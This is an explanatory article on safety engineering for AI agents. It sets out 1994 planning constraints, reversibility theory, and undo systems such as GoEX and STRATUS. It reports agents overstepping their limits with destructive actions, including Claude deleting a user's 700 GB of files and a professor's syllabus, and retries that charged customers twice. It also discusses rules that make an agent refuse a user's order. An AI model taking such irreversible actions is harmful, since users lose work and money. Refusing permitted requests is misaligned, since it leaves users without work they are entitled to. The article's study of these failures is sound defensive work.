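# Undoing an AI agent's mistakes versus preventing them: version control, snapshots and checks before action

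## What an agent changes, and what it means to put it back

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions, such as shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) or calls to online services, to reach a goal a person gave it. Some of those actions do damage. The people who build and run agents can limit the damage by having actions checked before they run, or by saving beforehand what is needed to reverse them. The two approaches have different drawbacks and fail in different situations, and much current engineering combines them.

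Suppose a user tells an agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes a file with the Unix command `rm paper.tex`. This frees space, but the file was the only copy of a paper the user was writing. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a "softbot", or software robot, is told to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files in LaTeX, the typesetting format of many academic papers, without first backing them up to tape.

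That was a thought experiment in 1994, but by 2026 it had become a recurring news story. In August, Anthropic's Claude deleted 700 GB of the developer Sebastien Guillemot's files, including a whole data folder and a week of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Guillemot had asked for a script to clear out temporary files left by other agents, and the loss happened during a safety test of that script. In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages and lost a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, which happened to have a copy; the agent did nothing to make the recovery possible.

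### Tool calls and states

Agents act through tool calls. A tool is a program an agent can run, such as a shell, a file editor or a payment service, and a tool call is one request to run it with particular inputs. A state is everything that is true at one moment about the part of the world under discussion. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, splits the result of each call into the text returned to the agent and the change in the outside state. It writes the change as a function, τ(Sₜ, aₜ) → Sₜ₊₁, where Sₜ is the state before the call aₜ and Sₜ₊₁ is the state after it. In the disk-space task, Sₜ is the list of files with their contents, aₜ is `rm paper.tex`, and Sₜ₊₁ is the same list without that file. The returned text is empty because `rm` prints nothing when it works.

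An agent's record of what it did may not match what happened. Suppose an agent renews a subscription. The payment service takes the money, but the network drops the confirmation and the agent receives only a timeout error. If it tries again, the customer pays twice. Sah and colleagues deliberately produced this fault in twelve workflows, and agents that simply retried left duplicate effects in 53% of trials. Those agents ran on two small open models, so the figure is probably a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026. The mismatch can occur with any model, though, so anyone who wants to put things back has to start from what happened.

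*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes a related distinction between an agent's epistemic state and the world state. The epistemic state is the agent's context, the conversation and information it has built up. Because this is only data, software can always cut it back to an earlier point. The world state may be restored fully, partly or not at all, depending on the action. If the conversation is cut back to just before the agent ran `rm paper.tex`, the agent has no trace of the deletion, but the file is still gone.

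### Four places an effect can land

How hard it is to put something back depends a lot on where the change landed.

- Project files, meaning the folder the user opened for the agent to work in. Most undo features in coding tools operate here, and even here they have holes. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, explains that the tool's checkpoints (copies of files to which the user can return) cover edits that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. They don't cover files that shell commands change. `rm` is a shell command, so `paper.tex` could sit in the middle of the project and the undo menu still wouldn't bring it back.
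- The rest of the machine: other folders, installed programs, settings, stored passwords. Guillemot's clean-up script had business only in `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files, and the loss fell on the data folder.
- Remote systems that the user controls, such as a cloud drive, a company database or a code-hosting account. The workflows in *UndoBench* span cloud services, customer records, databases, git, messaging, payments, storage and ticketing, and a lot of that work lands here. So did Baude's spare copy: a remote system can hold the rescue as well as the damage.
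- Other people's systems and minds: a co-author's inbox, a bank's ledger, what a reader now knows. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, observes that effects like these often have no literal undo, because the agent doesn't own the thing it changed. Of the 435 works that the survey coded, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism (a way to return to a saved state) at all.

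The borders between these places are not fixed. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's author flag whether the tool reaches out to external entities. But the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) concede that "external" might mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond the corporate network, depending on where the tool runs. A single command can also change several places at once. If `paper.tex` is in a folder that the user shares with a co-author, one `rm` may remove it from the user's disk, the sharing service and the co-author's laptop, and the co-author may notice. This depends on sync settings that the agent may never have checked.

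### Restoration and compensation

Restoration returns something to a recorded earlier state. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it.

Planning research formalizes restoration as reversibility. As *POLAR* (2026) summarizes it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions brings back the state before it. Weld and Etzioni thought most software actions were reversible in this sense, and gave the example of `compress`, which `uncompress` undoes. Different papers compress to different files, so the compressed file determines which paper it came from. But deleting `paper.tex` leaves the same directory listing whatever the file contained, so the text has to come from a copy elsewhere. With a copy, one command restores the same bytes to the same place. Zhai and colleagues accordingly list file creation and deletion as a reversible pair, but class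 the deletion of unique data without a backup as irreversible.

Suppose the agent had bought unwanted cloud storage instead of deleting anything. The seller can refund the money, but the purchase still happened. *Refund and cancel payments*, a guide for merchants from the payment company Stripe, describes what remains. Stripe keeps its processing fee from the original charge, and the customer sees a separate credit about 5 to 10 business days after the merchant issues the refund. The refund can fail, for instance because the bank account has closed, and then the merchant has to find another way to return the money. With some bank debits, the customer could be refunded twice if their bank starts a dispute while the merchant is already sending the money.

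How fully a merchant can undo a payment depends on timing. The merchant can cancel it at no cost before it completes. Shortly after the charge, a refund may go through as what Stripe calls a reversal. The charge then drops off the customer's statement and Stripe withholds no fee, which is close to restoration. Later, only compensation is possible.

Zhai and colleagues prove that if an agent takes an action that can only be compensated for, and the user's wishes then change to conflict with it, no algorithm can avoid the cost. This follows almost directly from their definition of such actions, which already includes the cost. The result is still useful in practice. A more capable model doesn't make refunds cheaper, but changing the tools does, for example by having them hold a payment for an hour before sending it.

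The line between restoration and compensation is less clear than the two examples suggest. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) created a table in SQLite, a small database engine, and then dropped it. When the table used automatic numbering, an empty internal table stayed behind. Almost nobody would care, but strictly speaking the database was not in its earlier state, and they treat the case as compensation, with a leftover that the owner accepts. Similarly, a copy of `paper.tex` from a backup might have a new modification date, which matters only if some other program reads the date. A claim of exact restoration therefore covers only the properties that somebody listed.

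### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set out what has to hold before anyone can call an action exactly restorable:

1. The earlier state is on record in full, either in a version history that the actor can reach or in a copy that something made before the action.
2. The actor can already write that state back, without another person stepping in.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

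These are definitions and not findings, so the way to judge them is to see whether they sort cases sensibly.

In the original story, `paper.tex` fails the condition that a full record of the earlier state exists, because it was the only copy and nobody had backed it up to tape. A log of the agent's commands doesn't help, since it contains `rm paper.tex` but not the paper's text. An old backup helps somewhat, but it may restore only last week's draft. Waghmare and Sufi got the same result with text that a user types into a web page. When the page had saved a copy only after the first edit, reopening it restored that edit and lost the rest in Chromium, Firefox and Safari.

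Now suppose that a backup tape does exist, but a university administrator has to fetch it. The text is safe, and the user will probably have it tomorrow. The restoration still fails on authority, because neither the agent nor the user can do it alone. This matters because the classification is meant to settle what an agent may do without asking, and an agent that counts on repairing its own mistakes has to be able to make the repair. Whether an action can be undone also depends on who is trying to undo it. A user who can log in to a cloud drive may be able to recover a file there, while an agent with only a local shell cannot.

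Outsiders are the hardest to account for. If the paper was private and went missing for five minutes, the condition holds. But if a co-author found it gone and spent the afternoon rewriting it from an old draft, restoring the file doesn't make up for the lost time. It may also overwrite the new draft if the two files have the same name. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the later work in all eight trials where another edit had followed the agent's.

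In another version of the task, the agent frees the space by moving `paper.tex` to a public web host, so the paper is never in danger of being lost. The record is complete, and the agent can download the file and delete the public copy without help. But anyone who opened the page in the meantime has read an unpublished paper. According to Waghmare and Sufi, no backup can undo a disclosure.

How much observation should count is less clear. A sharing service might automatically notify the co-author that a file is gone, and on a strict reading the condition then fails for nearly every change in a shared folder. Waghmare and Sufi adopt the convention of ignoring incidental notifications and counting only whether the underlying change is recoverable. They acknowledge that a reviewer who includes every possible notification will judge more actions irreversible. The convention seems reasonable for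 a missing draft, but less so if the notification itself contains private information.

### Check first, undo afterwards, or sort

There are three main positions on what to do when an agent is about to run `rm paper.tex`. The first is to check before acting. Weld and Etzioni's agent tests each action's written effects against a standing rule, such as never deleting a file that isn't backed up on tape, before adding the action to its plan. A more familiar check is a dialog box that lists the files to be deleted and requires a person's approval. The second position is to let the agent work and undo its mistakes afterwards, using the history in git (the version control system most programmers use), checkpoints, or snapshots of the whole disk. The third is to sort actions by whether anyone can undo them, let the harmless and restorable ones run, and hold back the rest.

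Preventing and undoing mistakes overlap in practice. Weld and Etzioni's agent may run `rm paper.tex` if it archives the file first. The archive is a precaution that makes the deletion permissible, and it is also what a user would restore from the next day. Waghmare and Sufi's rules let a deployment treat a private file edit as restorable from a saved copy only if it confirms the copy before the edit runs. When they made the copy unavailable in tests, their setup withheld the edit every time. Careful use of undo therefore includes a simple check that a good copy exists, but that check doesn't cover whether the deletion is wise.

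The three camps could probably agree quickly on a procedure for the paper on the disk. They disagree about the public web host, where a copy doesn't help, and about how often a person should have to answer prompts about unimportant files.

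## Preventing harm in the plan: constraints a planner checks before acting

The fullest early case for checking a plan for harm before acting is "The First Law of Robotics," a 1994 paper by Weld and Etzioni of the University of Washington. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which a robot must obey people unless obeying would harm someone. Weld and Etzioni wanted software to put avoiding harm above obedience in the same way, so they needed a definition of harm that a program could test.

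### The softbot and its planner

*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a working softbot that used a Unix shell to copy files between machines, send mail and look people up. A user filled in a form, for example to send every budget memo that isn't a draft to somebody called Mitchell at CMU. Software turned the form into a logical goal. A planner then searched for a sequence of commands that would reach the goal, using written descriptions of what each command needs and changes.

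This planner was sound, meaning that its plans would always reach the goal if the descriptions were accurate. But a sound plan can still have harmful side effects. Many plans bring disk use below 90%, including one that deletes the only copies of somebody's papers. Etzioni and Weld therefore wanted the softbot to be safe (it refuses to make destructive changes), tidy (it puts things back as nearly as it can), thrifty (it limits its use of valuable resources) and vigilant (it blocks people's own actions when these would have unintended consequences). They called these ideas "preliminary and as yet unimplemented". The 1994 work offers definitions, an algorithm and some worked cases, but no trials on a running agent.

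Weld and Etzioni considered other ways to keep an agent from doing harm. A designer could give it a utility function, which scores every state of the world, but the planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one. In the worst case, it would have to compare every plan. The agent could use a general logic of time to prove that each action is harmless, but this takes far too much computation. Engineers could also tune a simple reactive agent until it avoided harm, but they would have to repeat the work for every new goal and every user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni settled on constraints that are less expressive than a utility function but fit into an ordinary planner.

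### Dont-disturb: a condition that must survive every step

A dont-disturb constraint is a condition that no step of a plan may make false where it was true at the start. Formally, let the plan be the actions A₁, …, Aₙ. Let W₀ describe the world before the plan and Wⱼ the world after step j. C is a logical sentence, possibly with variables in it, and θ is any way of filling those variables with particular objects. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every θ and every step j from 1 to n:

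if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ can be read as "makes true". For the disk-space task, Weld and Etzioni use the constraint

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

where ∨ means "or". For anything named f, either a copy is on tape or f still exists as a file. An existing paper that nobody has archived meets the condition, because it is still a file. Deleting it makes both halves false.

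Because of the "if" in the definition, the constraint protects only conditions that are true in W₀. Suppose C requires all files belonging to a user named Gore to be closed to other readers, and one of them, `.plan`, is already open when the agent starts. The condition is false for that file in W₀, so the agent doesn't have to protect or close it. It only has to avoid adding new violations.

Rules of the form "always keep C true" may contradict each other, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of them is consistent. Dont-disturb constraints can't conflict in this way because they only forbid changes, so an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. If one constraint protects P and another protects not-P, the agent has to leave P alone.

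A file that the agent creates partway through its plan neither existed nor was on tape in W₀, so the agent may delete it without archiving it. This is sensible for the agent's own scratch files, but much less so for a file that a colleague saved to the same folder a minute after the agent started, which the definition also leaves unprotected.

### The violation test and four repairs

A planner of this kind builds a plan piece by piece. It picks a subgoal, finds an action that would achieve it, and considers adding that action. Weld and Etzioni put their check at this point. For each effect E of the candidate action and each constraint C, the planner computes violation(E, C), the condition under which E would break C. Their basic example is

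violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q

An action that makes P false breaks "P or Q" exactly when Q is false too. If the answer is plain "false", the effect can't break the constraint and the planner moves on. If the answer is "true", the effect always breaks it. Anything else is a condition that the planner can try to influence. Whenever the answer isn't "false", the planner has to make one of four repairs:

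- Disavow the effect. If it was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and can go into the plan. Deleting a file that never existed would be a case of this.
- Confront it. Some effects occur only under a condition. Renaming a file, for example, typically overwrites another file only if one already has the new name. The planner may add the action if it also takes on the subgoal of making that condition false at that moment, perhaps by moving the old file aside.
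- Evade it. Where the constraint offers an alternative, as in "P or Q", the planner can see to it that Q holds after the action. It works backwards from Q to what must be true before the action, and adds that as a subgoal.
- Refuse. The planner leaves the action out and backtracks to look for another way to reach the subgoal.

One test takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of elementary effects the action has and c is the number of elementary conditions in the constraint. Testing one effect against a constraint with two conditions takes about two comparisons. The repairs take longer. Disavowing, for instance, takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, because the planner has to look the effect up there.

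Weld and Etzioni found it harder to estimate how the constraints affect the search as a whole. Rejecting actions that violate them leaves the planner fewer options, which may speed up planning. But it may also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or never halt. Finding a plan that passes the check may therefore take a lot of computation, even though the check takes little.

### What happens to `rm paper.tex`

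Suppose the planner, looking for disk space, considers the command `rm paper.tex`. The command has the effect ¬isa(paper.tex, file): the paper stops being a file. Setting this against the tape constraint gives

violation = ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex)

The paper isn't on tape, so deleting it does harm. The planner can't disavow the effect, because the paper existed at the start, and it can't confront the effect, because `rm` deletes unconditionally. It can only refuse or evade.

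If the planner refuses to delete `paper.tex`, it looks for space elsewhere. If it evades, it adds the subgoal `written.to.tape(paper.tex)`, and the plan becomes "archive `paper.tex`, then run `rm paper.tex`". If neither works, for example because the tape drive is broken and the disk holds nothing else to remove, the planner has no safe plan. The agent should then decline the request, even though it was a direct order.

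The evading plan prevents harm by making a backup. It still removes the paper from the disk, as the careless plan would have, and has no step to restore it. The constraint rules out only a state in which no copy exists anywhere.

The guarantee also covers only what the constraint states. An agent that emptied `paper.tex` to zero bytes would free the same space, and the condition isa(paper.tex, file) would still hold. The condition would also hold if an agent copied the paper to a public web host. A designer who thought of these cases could add constraints for them.

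Outdated copies cause a similar problem. If the user archived the paper in March and rewrote it in April, written.to.tape remains true for the planner unless the description of editing includes making it false. Weld and Etzioni exclude general laws from which the planner could infer this, so each action's description has to list every fact the action changes.

### Restore: clean-up planned in advance

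Some conditions are worth keeping but not at every moment. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files first, and nobody minds as long as it compresses them again. For this Weld and Etzioni define restore constraints, conditions that a plan may break on the way but should make true again by the end. With G as the user's goal, a plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

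A restore(C) constraint restricts only the final state Wₙ, and it doesn't apply when the goal itself requires C to be false. Under restore(compressed(f)), an agent that uncompresses a report to print it must compress it again before finishing, unless the user asked for the report in uncompressed form. As with dont-disturb, the agent doesn't have to make C true if it was false at the start.

Dont-disturb constraints outrank the user's goal, which outranks restore constraints. If the only way to carry out a command leaves one file uncompressed, Weld and Etzioni think the agent should go ahead. Their formal definition is slightly stricter, allowing a mess only when the goal logically requires it. A plan that leaves a mess because the agent has no alternative therefore fails the definition, even though the agent still carries it out.

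The planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, ignoring tidiness. It then runs the same violation test on the plan's actions, this time against the restore constraints. If an effect breaks a condition that held at the start, the planner adds a clean-up goal. For an effect that covers many objects, such as uncompressing a whole folder, it adds one clean-up goal for each file that was compressed before. The planner then tries to extend the plan to meet these goals as well, dropping any it can't meet.

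For the printing task, phase one produces the plan "uncompress the report, print it". The test in phase two detects that uncompressing the report makes compressed(report) false, although it was true at the start. The planner then makes compressed(report) a goal and adds a final step that compresses the report again.

Cleaning up can cause new harm. Weld and Etzioni's example is wiping crumbs off a kitchen counter onto a clean floor. The planner therefore also runs the violation test on every action it adds in phase two, and then plans either to sweep the floor or to catch the crumbs as they fall. The harm can be much greater in software, where Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB to a clean-up script.

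The method fails when phase one makes a choice that phase two can't repair. Suppose a user wants to read an old archive. One program irreversibly converts the archive to a new format, and another reads it without changing it. Both let the user read the archive, and because phase one doesn't check for tidiness, it may pick the converter. Phase two then can't restore the old format and gives up the clean-up goal, although the other program would have met it. The planner could revise phase one's choices, but in the worst case it would have to search every way of reaching the user's goal.

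Weld and Etzioni report that the problem didn't arise in the cases they looked at. They explain this by noting that most actions are reversible and conjecturing that clean-up goals rarely interfere with each other, so the planner can usually handle them in any order. If both hold, the extra planning work grows only in proportion to the length of the plan.

Restore is a kind of undoing, except that the planner has looked for a way to reverse the change before the first command runs. The agent still makes the mess and cleans it up in a later step, so if the machine crashes between printing and compressing, the report stays uncompressed. Dont-disturb is prevention in the strict sense. Its condition has to hold after every step, so a crash between any two steps would leave the condition intact.

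### Are most actions reversible?

Planning researchers later studied which actions an agent can reverse, mostly for reasons specific to planning. For example, a planner that takes an irreversible action can end up in a state from which no plan reaches the goal.

Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, study reverse plans, which are sequences of actions that return an agent to the state it was in just before an earlier sequence. They call actions without a reverse plan committed choices. They point out that finding a reverse plan differs from ordinary planning, where the goal is given, because the state to return to is generally unknown.

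*Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, an earlier paper by Eiter, Erdem and Faber, shows that this sometimes matters less than one might expect. It describes an agent that throws toy blocks so badly that a block may land anywhere, but that can also carry a block to a chosen place without fail. Carrying the block back to its original place reverses the throw wherever the block landed. The same single step would also reverse a series of four throws and carries of that block. A different carrying action, which works only if the block is where the agent aimed, reverses the throw only if the throw was accurate.

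*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) defines reversibility in the general form that later work builds on. Let S be a set of states. An action a is S-reversible if, for every state s in S where the agent can take a, some sequence of actions leads from the result back to s. It is uniformly S-reversible if the same sequence works for all of those states. An action is universally reversible if it is S-reversible when S contains every possible state.

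An example with two actions shows how these definitions work. STRIPS, a standard notation in planning research, describes an action by three lists of facts: the ones it needs, the ones it adds and the ones it deletes. A state s is the set of facts that are true, and taking action a leads to

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

That is, strike out the deleted facts and then put in the added ones. Let there be two facts, *disk* (the paper is on the disk) and *tape* (a copy is on tape), and two actions:

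- *remove* needs *disk*, adds nothing and deletes *disk*;
- *fetch* needs *tape*, adds *disk* and deletes nothing.

The agent can take *remove* in two states. From {disk, tape} it leads to {tape}, and *fetch* then leads back to {disk, tape}. From {disk} it leads to the empty state, where neither action is possible. So *remove* is uniformly reversible when S contains only {disk, tape}. It is not reversible when S includes {disk}, so it is not universally reversible.

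Because of the tape constraint, the dont-disturb rule in this small world permits a deletion if and only if it is reversible. The planner avoids a violation by moving from {disk} to {disk, tape} before deleting anything.

The example leaves out the text of the paper. Suppose the agent could also write any text to the disk. Deleting an unarchived paper would then count as reversible, because writing out that paper's exact text would bring it back. It would not be uniformly reversible, since different papers need different texts. Plain reversibility guarantees that some plan restores the earlier state, but this doesn't help an agent that has no record of that state. A snapshot stores the earlier state, so nobody has to search for a reverse plan.

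Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, consider actions that change only variables appearing in their own preconditions. They prove that one fixed reverse plan can undo such an action in every state only if the plan involves no other variables. In their example, a truck drives from A to B on one-way roads. The drive is reversible in every state if roads lead from B to C and from C back to A, wherever the packages are. If the rules also require each destination to be free, the same detour may fail, because C might be occupied and the original drive never checked C.

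### Counting reversible actions

In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016), Daum, Torralba and colleagues ran a test that bears directly on the claim that most actions are reversible. They call an action undoable if, from every state that can actually arise, some plan leads back to the state before the action. They call it rectifiable under the weaker condition that some plan leads to a state where everything true before the action is true again, possibly with extra facts left over. They turned each check into a planning problem and ran it on sampled actions from 35 domains of a planning competition.

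In 9 of the 35 domains, a simple test showed that every action could be rectified in one step. In 4 more, the planner found longer undo plans. In 17 domains it proved many actions non-rectifiable, and the remaining 5 gave little or no result. These results are weaker evidence against Weld and Etzioni than they look, for two reasons. First, the competition domains include puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes and can easily get stuck, and their actions are a poor sample of what a softbot does. Second, the test covered some states that can never arise, which led it to mark many actions non-rectifiable in one domain where every action can be undone.

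Daum and colleagues also checked 35 operations for managing rented machines in Amazon's cloud, such as starting a virtual machine or changing its size. These are much closer to a softbot's work. All but one were undoable, and the exception, which creates a group of machines that grows and shrinks with demand, was still rectifiable.

That is good support for Weld and Etzioni's remark, which they meant about software and kitchens. But the cloud descriptions cover a resource's status, its links to other resources and its attributes, and do not appear to include the bytes on a disk. An agent might well be able to recreate a deleted disk with the same size and connections, and the customer would still have lost the data. As with exact restoration, whether an action counts as reversible depends only on the facts that somebody listed, so a shorter list makes more actions count as reversible.

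The proportion of reversible actions is probably the wrong measure of safety, because an agent that runs `compress` a thousand times and `rm` once can still lose the paper.

### How hard the question is

Checking whether an effect breaks a constraint takes a few comparisons. Deciding whether an action can be reversed is much harder in the worst case, and theorists have worked out how much harder:

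- For actions with predictable effects, deciding S-reversibility is PSPACE-complete when a logical formula describes S. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, note that this is exactly as hard as deciding whether a plan exists at all.
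- Limiting the length of the reverse plan helps less than one might hope. Morak and colleagues showed in 2020 that the question remains harder than finding an ordinary plan under the same kind of limit.
- Real action descriptions have blanks in them, such as "delete file f". Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, a paper of July 2026, prove that for such descriptions no algorithm can decide reversibility in general. With a fixed list of objects the problem becomes solvable, but it may need exponentially growing memory.
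- The same paper has one encouraging result. Asking for a single reverse plan that works in every state is no harder with blanks than without them. It is PSPACE-complete, and it drops to NP-complete (the level of many familiar scheduling puzzles) if the reverse plan has to be reasonably short.

These are worst cases, and the problem seems easier in practice. Daum and colleagues checked all 35 cloud operations in about 15 seconds. On the competition domains, their planner found most of its undo plans in under a second, though it took more than four minutes on each of two actions of a simulated satellite. Eiter and colleagues avoid most of the delay by computing a library of reverse plans beforehand, from which an agent can quickly put together the one it needs.

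Still, it makes sense for a planner to check for rule violations first, because this takes little computation, while finding out whether an action can be undone may require solving a separate planning problem.

### The case for constraints, and what it assumes

The best argument for Weld and Etzioni's approach is that it doesn't depend on being able to undo harm. A constraint that keeps Gore's files closed to other readers prevents a disclosure, which no backup could undo. Constraints can likewise prevent any harm that a designer can state as a condition on the world.

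The planner can also revise a harmful plan. Where a dialog box asks the user to accept or reject `rm paper.tex`, the planner can add an archive step or find another way to free the space, and it has to give up only when it runs out of options. The protection also doesn't depend on a tired user reading the prompt. The designer needs only a few rules about what must not happen, whereas a utility function would require a score for every outcome.

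All of this rests on the assumptions of classical planning, which Weld and Etzioni list openly:

- The agent has complete and correct information about the initial state.
- The agent is the only cause of change.
- Each action happens as a single indivisible step, with effects that the planner can predict completely.

The softbot didn't meet the requirement of complete information. Etzioni and Weld write in their softbot paper that its knowledge of the internet was bound to be "radically incomplete", so knowing of one Mitchell at CMU didn't let it conclude that there were no others. It ran a lookup command to find them all. An agent unsure whether a paper is on tape could likewise read the tape's index before deciding. But the 1994 algorithm for constraints doesn't allow for steps whose only purpose is to find things out. If the agent wrongly believes that the tape holds a copy, the violation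 test returns "false" and the agent goes ahead with the deletion.

The requirement that nobody else changes anything does not hold in a shared folder. A co-author may save a new version of the paper between the archive step and the deletion. The deletion would then remove the new version, even though the plan was safe under the planner's assumptions.

Assuming that actions have predictable effects is also a strong assumption. Med and colleagues study actions with several possible outcomes and distinguish weak reversibility, where the agent may be able to return to the earlier state, from strong reversibility, where it is certain to. Deciding whether an action is weakly reversible is still PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether it is strongly reversible is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

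They also describe a problem that arises when two different starting states can lead to the same intermediate state. A procedure that uses only the current state can't determine which starting state to return to, so it isn't guaranteed to work for both. An agent with a record of where it started wouldn't have this problem.

All three assumptions depend on someone having written down what every command does. The softbot could plan only with commands that a programmer had described, including those for new internet services, which limited the softbot but also protected users. Agents that write their own shell commands have no such limit. A one-line script can contain a loop, a wildcard and a variable that turns out to be empty, and no one has listed its effects in advance. To check the script in Weld and Etzioni's sense, a planner would first have to work out what it will do.

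Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that their scheme has limits. "Some changes cannot be restored," they write, and some resources are meant to be used up, as eggs are in making an omelette. They suggest a further constraint, min-consume, that would make an agent use as little as possible of a valuable resource. But they note that finding the plan that uses the least may require examining every plan, which they had rejected utility functions partly to avoid.

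They had doubts about vigilance too, because an agent that watched over its user might tidy up while the person was still working, and they expected people to find that extremely annoying. They also left open whether an agent can make trade-offs without the heavy computation of decision theory. A dont-disturb constraint allows no trade-offs. It protects a worthless draft as firmly as a finished book, so if the user wants the draft gone and the tape is full, the agent has to refuse.

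## Letting the agent act and undoing mistakes: git, checkpoints and snapshots

A user who can restore deleted files doesn't have to decide beforehand which ones to protect. If a copy has been saved, an agent can delete the worthless draft that Weld and Etzioni's planner would have to keep, and the user can restore it later if it turns out to matter.

### The argument for recovery

Saving a copy takes much less knowledge than checking a plan, because it doesn't require knowing what a command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and in dozens of them the text of the command gave little warning of what it would do. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` but didn't escape the character, so the shell expanded it into the path of the user's home directory and the command deleted that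 directory. A backup of the home directory would have protected equally well against this mistake, a bad plan or a malicious script.

Being able to undo mistakes also lets the agent work without stopping to ask permission, and the user can review an hour of changes in one sitting. It makes trial and error possible too. A programmer who can't tell which of two fixes is right will often just try one, and an agent can do the same if a failed attempt leaves nothing behind.

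Patil, Zhang and colleagues made this argument early in *GoEX* (2024), for agents that edit files and use online services and databases. They distinguish "pre-facto" validation, where a person checks what the agent proposes to do, from "post-facto" validation, where the person checks the result. They argue that judging the result is often much easier because reading unfamiliar code is hard, and they compare it to baking, where tasting the cake is probably more useful than inspecting the recipe. They allow that an audit report is different, since a reader may care how the auditor reached the conclusions, and they describe their advocacy as "somewhat philosophical".

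GoEX itself is a runtime, a program that carries out an agent's actions on its behalf. It has two ways to undo a file change:

- Reversal. The language model writes a command and a second command that should undo it. GoEX copies the folder into a container (an isolated environment), runs both commands on the copy and compares the files before and after.
- Versioning. GoEX saves the folder in git and undoes a change by returning to the saved version.

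Suppose the agent proposes `mv draft.tex paper.tex`, with `mv paper.tex draft.tex` as the undo. If `paper.tex` already exists, the first command overwrites it and the undo doesn't bring it back. The test should catch this because a file is missing at the end. But the model also writes the test, which may compare only file names and so miss changes to a file's text.

Versioning avoids that problem because nobody has to think of the right reverse command. But Git tracks only the folder where it was set up, so GoEX keeps the agent inside that folder. Saving many versions of a large folder also takes a lot of space, so above 200 MB (by default) GoEX may use Git LFS, an extension for large files. For effects that can't be undone, such as a sent email, Patil and colleagues instead limit what the agent has permission to touch. They present a design but report no trials of how often the undo works.

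### STRATUS: measuring undo and retry

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) did run such trials in *STRATUS*, on agents that repair faults in cloud services. The trials used Kubernetes, a platform that runs programs across groups of machines and keeps a written description of the state each component should be in. Undoing a change there mostly means giving the platform the old description again, and the platform then changes the component to match it.

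STRATUS has a detection agent and a diagnosis agent, which can only read, a mitigation agent, which makes changes, and an undo agent. A repair goes as follows:

1. The mitigation agent records the state of the system.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands. STRATUS puts each change on a stack, along with the state needed to reverse it.
3. The mitigation agent measures how bad the fault is now.
4. If the fault is no worse than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent works back through the stack, newest change first, and the mitigation agent can try another plan.

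The measure of badness is a severity score for each state s:

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service guarantees, and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a total outage has a score of infinity.

STRATUS compares severity only at the start and end of a plan, so a repair can make things worse partway through. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a repair moves work off a faulty machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 while the machine is out of service, then falls to 9, so the changes stay. A rule that had to hold after every step, like dont-disturb, would have blocked this repair. In another example, the agent installs a faulty version of a program, severity climbs from 15 to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15.

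Chen and colleagues prove that severity after any completed or undone plan never exceeds its starting value. Either the changes stay, in which case severity didn't rise, or the undo agent restores the earlier state exactly. The proof assumes exact restoration, which is the hard part. To come close to it, STRATUS lets only one agent write at a time and refuses any command that has no undo. It also rewrites some destructive commands, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent asked to delete it. STRATUS therefore relies on fairly strict checks before action as well as on undo.

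The guarantee also covers only what the severity score measures. If a repair deleted records without setting off an alert, the score would not change and STRATUS would keep the result.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. With the model GPT-4o, it fixed 9 of 13 problems in AIOpsLab, against 6 for the best competing agent, and 9 of 18 in ITBench, where the benchmark's own agent managed about 9%. To find out how much of this came from undoing, they removed parts of the system and ran the 13 problems again:

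| Version of STRATUS | Problems fixed, of 13 | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries, without undoing the failed attempt | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries, after undoing the failed attempt | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

This is good evidence that retrying helps mainly when the agent starts again from a clean state. Without undo, each failed repair added damage to the original fault, and retrying solved only one more problem. The version without undo also took longer overall. STRATUS relied on retries, making at least one in over 80% of the problems and five or more in over 30%.

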